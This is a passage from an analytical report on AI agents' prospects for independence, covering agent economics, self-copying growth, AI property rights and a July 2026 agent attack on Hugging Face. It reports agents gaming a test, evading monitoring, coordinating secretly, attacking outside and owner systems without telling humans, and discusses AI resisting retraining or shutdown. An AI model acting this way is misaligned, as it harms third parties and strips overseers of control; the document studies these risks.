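The Hugging Face incident has also weakened the claim that control is not particularly hard. Sceptics could cite two security companies in reply. Bitdefender says that OpenAI had failed to isolate its testing system, so the agents had no robust defence to defeat, and that the company should answer for it. The title of Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* makes much the same point. If they are right, ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack. Yet OpenAI knew more about its models than anyone else and had every reason to contain them, and by Platformer's account it did not notice the attack for several days. Its main competitors disclosed similar failures. Control without alignment may well be possible, but some of the best-equipped companies have found it hard.

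Audits depend on records that the agent cannot alter. Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, cited unnamed sources who said that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If agents did this, the factory owner's accountant could no longer trust the order log. Companies can keep their logs on separate machines, though this again takes more care than the word "ordinary" suggests.

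The incidents did little to weaken the claim that people and institutions hold most of the power. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and at its expense. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a conventional response, in which the company cancelled the stolen credentials, tightened access to its machines and called in outside investigators and the police. The attack left no agent with any territory, money or legal rights.

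### What Narayanan and Kapoor have replied

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis difficult to test with the measurements that other people collect. They also said that AI was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. That claim looks weaker now that AI leads a growing part of the research at Anthropic, although people there still choose the problems.

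Their later essays defend the position on particular points. In June 2026 they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August they used two case studies to argue that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In May they had questioned whether AI's risks call for extraordinary government intervention, and urged governments not to skip the hard work of ordinary regulation. No title on their list of main essays, which runs to August, refers to the attack on Hugging Face.

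They have said what kind of evidence would challenge the thesis, and they plan to turn their agent-testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that detects when agents become able to transform a particular field. Rapid adoption by hospitals and courts, within a year or two, would be strong evidence against the thesis if those institutions then found that they could not withdraw the agents. The agents' ability alone would not refute it, because the thesis holds that such institutions will be slow to use them.

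## Whether AI agents can pay for themselves and grow

Developers paid to run the agents in the incidents of 2026, so sceptics can fairly say that those agents were never close to independence. An agent that earned its own money would be in a different position. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of a shop that one of its models ran, says an AI that could improve itself and earn money without people would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

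How much an AI agent could grow depends on how much money it has left after paying its costs, and on how that surplus changes once many other agents offer the same work.

### What an agent earns and what it costs

An agent's surplus per hour is its pay multiplied by its success rate, less the cost of compute and of everything else it needs:

s = wq − c − k

Here w is the price of an hour's work, q is the share of the work that customers accept and pay for, and c is the cost of compute. The term k covers storage, software tools, payment fees and the time the agent spends looking for customers.

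Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns $5 for designing a poster and spends 75 cents on running costs. It would break even if customers paid for only 15% of its posters. These figures are only illustrative, and a poster that costs 75 cents to make is unlikely to sell for $5 for long.

Compute is the easiest cost to estimate. Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index on which the price of a million tokens fell from more than $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents by 5 September.

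Suppose an agent charges $4 an hour, an invented price that would undercut most people in rich countries, and customers pay for half of its work. If it runs on a model as cheap as MiniMax-M2.5, it takes in $2 an hour, spends $1 on compute and 50 cents on everything else, and keeps 50 cents. It would lose money if customers paid for less than 37.5% of the work. Success rates above and below that level are both realistic, judging by OpenAI's October figures for its research agents. The price of compute matters just as much, since at June's prices the agent would have lost at least 50 cents an hour if it used a million tokens an hour.

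The agent could instead rent chips and run an open-weight model itself. In 2025, specialist providers rented out Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and a large model needs several. A lone agent with $1.50 an hour to spend on compute could not afford a server with eight of them at $20 an hour. But such a server can run many agents at once, so fourteen with that budget could share it. Buying tokens is cheaper for a single agent, but the seller can close its account. Agents can therefore stop depending on token sellers more easily as a group, although they would still depend on the server's owner.

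Agents also need a way to pay. Banks check who their customers are, so an agent with no legal identity would probably have to use cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name sellers of model access that accept it and say some cloud services are starting to accept it too.

### Shops that AI agents have run

In the best-documented trials, AI agents have run shops, which takes many of the same skills as running other businesses. In early 2025 Anthropic set up a shop in its San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments, and let a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

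Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers, and brought back discount codes within days of announcing a plan to end them. Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to poor tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to requests.

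The company then tried newer models with better software. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that Claudius had opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Another agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less, because it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling.

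This was a real improvement, but on a tiny scale. In one message, the chief executive reported revenue of $2,649 against a target of $15,000 for the quarter. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. People also still stocked the shelves and stepped in when it had problems with customers. When Anthropic handed a machine over to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

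Andon Labs later opened full-size shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company leased premises in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna chose the stock and managed two human employees. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, by its own estimate. Rent alone is half of that. Five months after opening, Luna had $60,000 left, and Slashdot quotes a visiting reporter who found that sales were far below the cost of tokens.

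Mona, the agent running a café in Stockholm, has done no better. The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000. By May it had sold $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, although *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) notes that much of the money went on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in, before counting the coffee, the premises and the baristas.

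Some of this was due to poor judgment. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and stopped ordering all fresh food. This eliminated the waste, but customers who came in for lunch left again. It is a small example of Christiano's worry about machines that improve a measure at the expense of its purpose.

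Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is much more optimistic. In June he said that the vending machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted people could do much better. He expects companies with no human staff to threaten existing ones, perhaps within two years for a business like Walmart. He sells the technology, so he has a commercial interest in these claims. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent orders to one of Andon Labs' agents. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the goods were due. Petersson himself says that agents do best in simple businesses and struggle with many requests at once.

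The shops are weak evidence about what agents could earn elsewhere. Andon Labs opened them to find out where agents fail, and an agent trying to maximise its profit would be unlikely to rent a shop in San Francisco. Online work has no rent or perishable stock, and fewer surprises. But these agents also had help that a sovereign agent would lack. Andon Labs provided the capital, signed the lease and formally employed the staff, and some customers came out of curiosity.

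### A simulated year, and a platform that promised more

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, which can test many models without physical stock. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version has an agent run a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers, prices, daily fees and disruptions such as dishonest suppliers. The score is an average over five runs. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the starting balance as $500 and the daily fee as $2.

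In August 2026 the company reported on a version in which three models competed on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is roughly $30 per simulated day, which would cover a cheap model running around the clock at a dollar an hour but leave almost nothing to pay a person to fill the machine.

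According to the unofficial summary, a run of the single-agent version uses 60 to 100 million output tokens, which the agents' instructions price at $100 per million, or $6,000 to $10,000 for the year. At September's index price, the same tokens would cost less than $100, although the best models cost more than the average. Whether an agent can support itself may therefore depend more on which model it uses than on how well it runs the business.

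The developers of Conway, the platform launched in February 2026, claimed to have an AI that sustains itself without human help, which is much more than any of these trials has shown. An agent that can hold cryptocurrency and rent a server has shown only that it can spend money. To show that it can support itself, it would have to earn more than it spends, from customers who want the work, for months after its founder's first deposit has run out. Money from people who find the experiment exciting is a kind of sponsorship, and it is likely to stop when the next experiment appears. Audited accounts, unlike a launch announcement, could show whether an agent supports itself.

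### How quickly a profitable agent could multiply

An agent with a surplus can save up to start a copy. If starting one costs F and the agents reinvest their whole surplus s, their number grows at a rate of s/F. Copying the software costs very little, but a new agent needs money for compute until its first customers pay, and perhaps for deposits and new accounts. Suppose this comes to $200, another invented figure. The agent in the earlier example keeps $12 a day, so a population of such agents grows by 6% a day and doubles about every twelve days.

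After a year, a single agent would have become about 1.7 billion. That will not happen, because there is nowhere near enough paid work or computing power for so many, but even a surplus of 50 cents an hour could produce very rapid growth until something stopped it. The surplus also affects how quickly defenders must remove agents to stop the growth. If they shut down 6% of the agents each day, the agents would spend their whole surplus on replacements and their number would stay the same.

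The growth rate assumes that agents have the technical skill to set up their copies. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models can do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, but its tests use simplified settings and do not show that a model could complete the whole process in real conditions. The newsletter Hyperdimensional regards sovereign agents as inevitable and the cost of compute as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. But it calls the eventual number of these agents deeply unclear, because operating independently might not be very profitable.

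### Why competition pushes pay down

As the agents in the example multiply, they compete for the same kind of work, and customers can pay less. If the price falls by just a quarter, to $3 an hour, and customers accept half the work, each agent earns $1.50 an hour and spends $1.50, so the population stops growing. Hyperdimensional predicts much the same in online gig work, where agents would bid the price down until it covered little more than "subsistence".

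Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about people in 1798. He thought any rise in wages would lead to more children, whose labour would bring wages back down. Wages in the industrial countries stayed up because output grew faster than the population. It would be much harder for output to grow faster than the number of agents, since a copy takes minutes to make and can start work at once. Cheaper compute would not help agents for long, because it would lower every agent's costs and competition would force them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

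In Vending-Bench, the competing agents tried to avoid this by agreeing on prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Human cartels often fail because their members undercut each other in the same way, and an agreement among thousands of agents would be harder to keep than one among three. But copies of a single model might trust one another more than rivals do, so the result does not rule out successful price-fixing.

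Agents that own themselves would also have to compete with agents that belong to companies. A company can buy compute in bulk or use its own chips. It may have a better model that it doesn't sell to others, and customers may prefer a supplier with an address, insurance and a reputation to lose. Suppose these advantages reduce its compute costs to 60 cents an hour and its other costs to 30 cents, and raise its success rate to 60%. All of these figures are invented, but they illustrate how quickly small advantages add up.

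| Price of an hour's work | Surplus of a self-owned agent | Surplus of a company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $0.00 | $0.90 |
| $2 | −$0.50 | $0.30 |

At $2 an hour, the company still makes a profit while the self-owned agent runs out of money. The company might well choose such a price to get rid of the competition.

Self-owned agents have no shareholders to pay and could work indefinitely without making a profit, whereas a company would eventually move its money somewhere more profitable. They might also ignore taxes and regulations. These advantages could let them undercut company-owned agents with the same compute costs and success rates. But companies' advantages come from size and legal standing, which a newly independent agent would be unlikely to have, so self-owned agents would probably survive mainly where companies do not want to compete.

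### Income from crime

Crime is one market where lawful companies don't compete. Hyperdimensional guesses that many sovereign agents will commit or assist crimes. In the model, a criminal agent has a higher w, so it could afford to copy itself faster. But police, banks and cloud providers would have a much stronger reason to remove it, and it would have to compete with human criminals who use AI. Anthropic also warns that people could use money-making agents to finance harmful activities. Stolen money would be most valuable to an agent at the start, when it might pay for the first few hundred copies. Crime would work less well as a permanent source of income, because the more an agent takes from its victims, the harder they and their governments will try to shut it down.

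### How large such a population could become

A company with sales of $100 billion a year is among the largest in the world. An agent that takes in $2 an hour around the clock would bring in $17,520 a year, so matching that company's sales would take about 5.7 million agents. That is about 190 times as many as Anthropic had working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. If the number of agents started at one and grew 6% a day, it could reach 5.7 million in about nine months, if nothing got in the way.

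Demand would limit their growth long before then. In 2024 clients spent about $4 billion through Upwork, one of the largest websites for freelance work. If agents won all of that work and each earned $2 an hour around the clock, it would support fewer than 230,000 of them. Lower prices would attract new customers, including some with work that nobody would pay a person to do. But total spending would rise only if the amount of work grew faster than the price fell, and the agents would have to share that spending with people and companies' agents.

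Compute could become the tighter limit if demand for AI keeps growing. At a dollar an hour each, 5.7 million agents would spend $50 billion a year on compute, and would bid against the companies that build and use the best models. When compute becomes scarce, its price rises, and the agents with the smallest surplus stop first. If token prices doubled or halved within a few months, it would hardly matter to a large company with savings, but it could wipe out agents that barely broke even. However, cloud providers that earned billions from the agents would have a reason to want them to survive, and might argue against rules requiring providers to cut them off.

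Competition matters most for power, because it determines how much money the agents have left after paying for compute. At a price of $3 an hour, matching the company's sales would take 7.6 million agents, and they would have nothing left over. A population that size could be very disruptive or very useful without gaining much power. Demand and compute could both grow a great deal without changing this, since more work or cheaper chips would mostly bring in more agents.

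An agent would be an exception if it had something its competitors could not copy, such as a trusted name, exclusive data, a patent or a stake in a data centre. It could then charge more than its costs for years, as successful companies do. Petersson predicts that firms with no human staff will undercut existing ones. That could happen in this way, but so far those firms have human owners who would keep the profit. To keep the profit itself, an agent would need a secure way to hold property.

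## Whether the law should let AI agents own property

An AI agent that earns a surplus cannot legally keep it. Merchants once had a milder form of this problem. The partners in a medieval trading venture owned its goods jointly, so a partner's death could break up the business, and anyone with a claim against it had to sue the partners. Towns, monasteries and universities avoided these problems by obtaining charters that let them own land and go to court under a single name. Rulers later granted similar charters to traders. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) counts the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, among the first modern companies to receive legal personhood. From 1844, founders in England could register a company without asking for a charter or an act of Parliament.

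According to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), lawmakers gave companies these powers so that people could pool resources and limit their liability, and were not thinking of creating economic actors that run themselves. People have so far done companies' thinking, but software may soon be able to do it instead.

### What an AI agent can hold today

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) says that, as a result, an AI system cannot own property, has no citizenship or legal home, and cannot suffer any meaningful punishment. The essay adds that AI systems cannot accumulate or spend money. In practice, some now do, because whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can move the money in it.

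Controlling money is much less secure than owning it. If a customer takes an agent's work and refuses to pay, the agent cannot sue. If a thief empties its account, no court will order the thief to repay the agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an agent's owner can also take everything it earns and forbid any deal that does not benefit the owner.

An agent whose maker has died or disappeared may have no clear owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) compares this to land with a disputed title, which people hesitate to buy, maintain or lend against. The paper favours giving ownership to the party the AI came from. If nobody qualified, governments could probably treat the agent's money as ownerless and take it, as many do with unclaimed estates.

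### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an AI system could get most of the benefits of legal standing without any change in the law. His method uses a limited liability company, an American form of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules. A person sets up the company as its only owner and signs an agreement that it will do whatever a particular program decides. She then transfers some money to the company and resigns. If the company still legally exists after she leaves, it can own property, sign contracts and sue as the program directs.

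Critics doubt the company would survive. Delaware law, for example, normally requires a company that loses its last member to dissolve unless a new one joins within a limited time. Bayern replies that the founder's agreement can override many such rules. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that judges would refuse to read company law in a way its drafters never intended. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks the arrangement would work and fears criminals would use it. LoPucki also doubts states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registration fees.

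A founder could avoid this dispute by staying on as a member and never interfering. The company's legal position would then be much more secure, but the founder could still take its money or close it down, so the program's power would be delegated.

At least three US states have barred AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws would not necessarily stop Bayern's company, because the company is the legal person and the program only runs it. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would come closer to stopping it, since the bill would forbid AI systems to own property or serve as a company's managers or directors.

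Elsewhere, politicians have been more willing to consider the idea. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that lawmakers consider a specific legal status for robots, as *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, recounts. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, according to Brakel. One willing country might be enough, because countries usually recognise companies formed under one another's laws. Other countries would have to decide whether to make an exception for a company that no person controls.

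### Separating duties from rights

Courts can hold something to account without giving it all the rights of a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. Leibo and colleagues set aside whether an AI system is conscious and ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give it. They take the approach from Elinor Ostrom, whose work with Edella Schlager showed that communities divide ownership in the same way, so that someone may, for instance, have the right to use land but not to sell it.

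The most useful example from Leibo and colleagues is the ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can hear a case against the ship itself, then sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. The ship doesn't have to be conscious for this to work. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize the operating funds of an ownerless agent, or "arrest" its software. They contrast the ship with New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, so its personhood has more to do with people's duties towards it. A community might one day feel similar duties to an AI system that had preserved its language and history for generations.

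People can sue a ship even though it owns nothing, and a legislature could likewise make agents answerable for harm without letting them accumulate wealth. But a ship eventually has to enter a port, where it can be seized, whereas an agent might have copies in ten countries. Leibo and colleagues therefore want each agent to have an "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, through which courts and customers could reach it. An agent with debts might still abandon its registered identity and start again under another. Owning property would give it a reason not to, because it would lose the property along with the identity.

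### Trade instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want AI systems to have property partly for this reason. They also argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm would make a violent conflict between people and AI less likely. They have in mind systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead, and have goals that partly conflict with human ones.

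They model the situation as a game between people and AI, with illustrative payoffs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it includes anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI refrains |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
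| People refrain | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI doesn't attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

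A company whose AI model shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company delete the current model to replace it. This gives the current model a reason to resist.

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down might help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose people make the AI work for them but have to treat it better than they otherwise would. The AI must receive more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The arrangement is therefore possible only if the prize for a one-sided attack exceeds 4,000. Even then, the AI would doubt that people would keep to the arrangement, since they would lose money by doing so.

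Trade works differently because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce that kind of contract, but not a promise of peace, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each exchange gives both sides 3 points, and they can then trade again. A one-sided attack still gives the attacker 5,000 points but ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000 points, so if both expect at least that many exchanges, each gains more by trading than by attacking.

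Even then, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If trade would bring each side a total of V, a side does better to trade only if the chance that the other will also trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That chance must be above 50% for a V of 6,000, and above 10% for a V of 14,000. If V is barely more than 5,000, each side must be almost certain that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as a sacrifice that signals people's intent to cooperate.

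Their figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that both sides value a distant exchange as much as the next one. They say relaxing this assumption would generally just raise the number needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total payoff from trade is only 3,000, however many exchanges the two sides hope to make. The chance has to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than a prize of 5,000. Other payoffs would change the threshold, but trade will not keep the peace if either side expects it to end soon.

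### What the game takes for granted

An AI that weighs a war today against thousands of future trades needs goals that stay the same for that long. Developers often retrain and replace their models, and a new version may not want what the old one was saving for. The agents that risked their own runs in the attack on Hugging Face showed little concern for future earnings. The game-theoretic model also treats AI as one player and people as another. Identical copies of an AI might act as one, but if they did not, a few could break a peace that the rest wanted. Among people, a company gets the benefit of shutting down its AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

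Trade can last only if people still have something to sell. They can sell land and equipment just once, so in the long run they would have to sell their labour. Here Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone slower than you if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could save its computing time for something it valued more, even if it could do the maintenance better itself.

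This depends on what the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would rather seize the power supply than use any of it to keep people alive. Comparative advantage also implies only that hiring people is worthwhile at some wage, which might not cover food and rent.

The model also assumes that neither side is sure of an easy victory. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original total on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. An AI certain to win with few losses would not have this reason to compromise. Salib and Goldstein therefore concentrate on "moderate-power" systems, which people cannot reliably control but would not expect to lose to. They concede that rights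 would make matters worse if such a system used its wealth to become unbeatable and then no longer needed people.

That is plausible, since money buys computing power and research. Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also have no general right to copy themselves or keep their activities private. These limits are sensible, but a government would have to detect and punish breaches, which is hardest with the most capable systems.

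Salib and Goldstein also claim that rights, if they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This follows only if conflict is close to certain without rights. If developers can train AI systems to accept shutdown, or can contain them by other means, there is no dilemma to resolve, and rights would give AI wealth while adding very little safety.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from trade between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before going to war in 1914. AI agents might also be able to copy themselves and do every job better than people, which neither side could do in any of these cases.

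### Whether a ban would make things worse

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposes a full ban on sovereign agents. He thinks denying them lawful work would push them into crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade more harmful.

Ball would rather give every agent a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for someone, the people it dealt with could trace it to that person, who would answer for negligence or misuse. Agents without an owner could trade as long as they obeyed the law. Those that committed crimes would go on a blacklist that excluded them from the legitimate economy, and the authorities could freeze their assets. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents could do in the physical world, because he does not want them buying and bulldozing the houses on his block. People could still post anonymously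 online, but they could not anonymously rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic genetic material.

The identifier might belong to a single agent or to a whole family of models. If it belonged to a family, crimes by some copies could put every ownerless copy of that model on the blacklist. Ball thinks this would give AI systems that help build their successors a reason to make those successors law-abiding. It would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and someone could sabotage those agents by committing crimes with the same model.

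The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. Drug bans are hard to enforce largely because millions of people want drugs and have no lawful substitute. Customers who want cheap work from an AI agent can get it from one that a company owns, so a ban on ownerless agents would affect them little. Still, an outlawed agent has nothing to lose by committing a crime. Salib and Goldstein say the same of an AI that expects people to shut it down.

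Ball admits that nobody is close to building the identification system, and he doubts that the US government could manage it. The system would work only if most banks and cloud providers checked identifiers. If they did, governments could use the same checks to enforce a ban, so his scheme would remove much of the practical objection to one.

### Property as a route to lasting power

The main argument against letting AI agents own property is that ownership lets them turn temporary success into lasting power. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that AI systems able to accumulate and use wealth would be a new class of economic actor, whose interests might conflict with people's. An AI's investments could affect any number of people, whereas a medical decision it makes for one patient has limited effects. The paper also cautions against letting AI manage someone else's property, since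 a manager can effectively become its owner. It suggests that current law may be able to offer AI agents only a limited expense budget.

*Against Coercion* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It proposes that AI systems should have a right to own their weights and the compute they need, as inalienable as people's right to bodily integrity. Agents would then no longer depend on rented servers, which would remove one of the best means of controlling them.

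An AI system that owned property could still be subject to the law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance rights against one another, and that a government that followed due process could still switch off an AI system with rights. An agent with a registered company and a bank account would also be easier to trace and fine than one with a hidden cryptocurrency account. At first, legal ownership would make an agent more dependent on the state, which could freeze or confiscate its property.

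That dependence might weaken as the agent grew richer. It could hire good lawyers, employ thousands of people and pay a lot of tax, and a government would be reluctant to lose the jobs and revenue. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and override AI rights if AI systems did something frightening, but an agent that wanted to keep its property would have a strong reason to avoid doing so.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the fear that AI-run companies, or "A-corps", would lead to oligarchy and gradual disempowerment. It argues that somebody will profit from automation in any case, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. The A-corps it describes have human owners, who are unlikely to let the AI spend their assets on its own aims. These arguments are weaker for an agent that owns itself, because it could keep its fortune together indefinitely, while human owners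 eventually die and their heirs divide or spend the money.

Medieval kings had a similar problem with the Church, which never died or left heirs, so land that people gave it tended to stay there. In 1279 Edward I of England banned further transfers of land to it. Legislators could set limits for AI agents too, such as a cap on what each may own or a licence that expires unless a public body renews it. An agent could then own enough to pay its debts without accumulating wealth indefinitely. But the English Crown soon began to sell exemptions, and limits on AI agents would also last only as long as governments were willing to enforce them.

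## Whether AI agents could act together and withstand a state

Limits on what AI agents may own work only as well as governments can enforce them. A government can easily stop one agent on a rented server, but it might struggle against thousands of agents that worked together, ran in several countries and controlled machinery. To hold out, the agents would have to support one another and have sources of chips, electricity and repairs that a hostile government could not cut off.

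### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of large-scale cooperation between AI agents comes from the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult cybersecurity test. It intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened instead. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

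The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its problems cannot be solved in the way the rules require. Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one discovered that it could leave notes where other agents would see them. About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mostly on 11 and 12 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

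The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they found a way to get the right answers without solving the problems, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. Most of them were looking for information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. In fact, the scorer checked only the answers. None of this improved the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

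Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and some of them went on to break into its own systems until an alert on 19 July. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had shut down the research model and closely related models and locked away their weights. Six days later it found one more version still running.

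The agents were rogue but did not have independent power, because they ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could end their work once it understood what was happening. An owner's ability to switch off its agents is much less useful, though, if it learns of an attack a week late. OpenAI was slow to act because it had not noticed the agents, and it had missed earlier chances too. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June advised that the test did not need to be stopped. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it wiped an earlier board, but the agents had a new one within days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, warns that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

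### How the agents divided the work

One agent became the main organiser of the cheating. It took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same problem but less time left, and then sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed part of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this organiser. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, in which participants specialised in separate "lanes".

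The agents also developed rules. An agent could tell others to "hold", meaning leave something alone for now, or could "veto" a plan. When one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first dropped it. In another case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up how others had handled such absences, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

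The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Some agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, then forgot its doubts when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

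More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew joined in, although many had recognised that it was outside their task or unethical. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined outright, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". A handful of agents considered telling a human about the attack, but none did.

The agents may have been so cooperative because OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents. OpenAI thinks this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed delegation. If so, different training could weaken the habit, and OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. The investigators also warn that their analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. They had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had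 taken part in the attack. They say the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### Whether AI systems from different makers would side together

The agents on the message board came from one company and had nearly the same goal. But a joint force of AI systems would probably have to include systems that different companies had built for different purposes.

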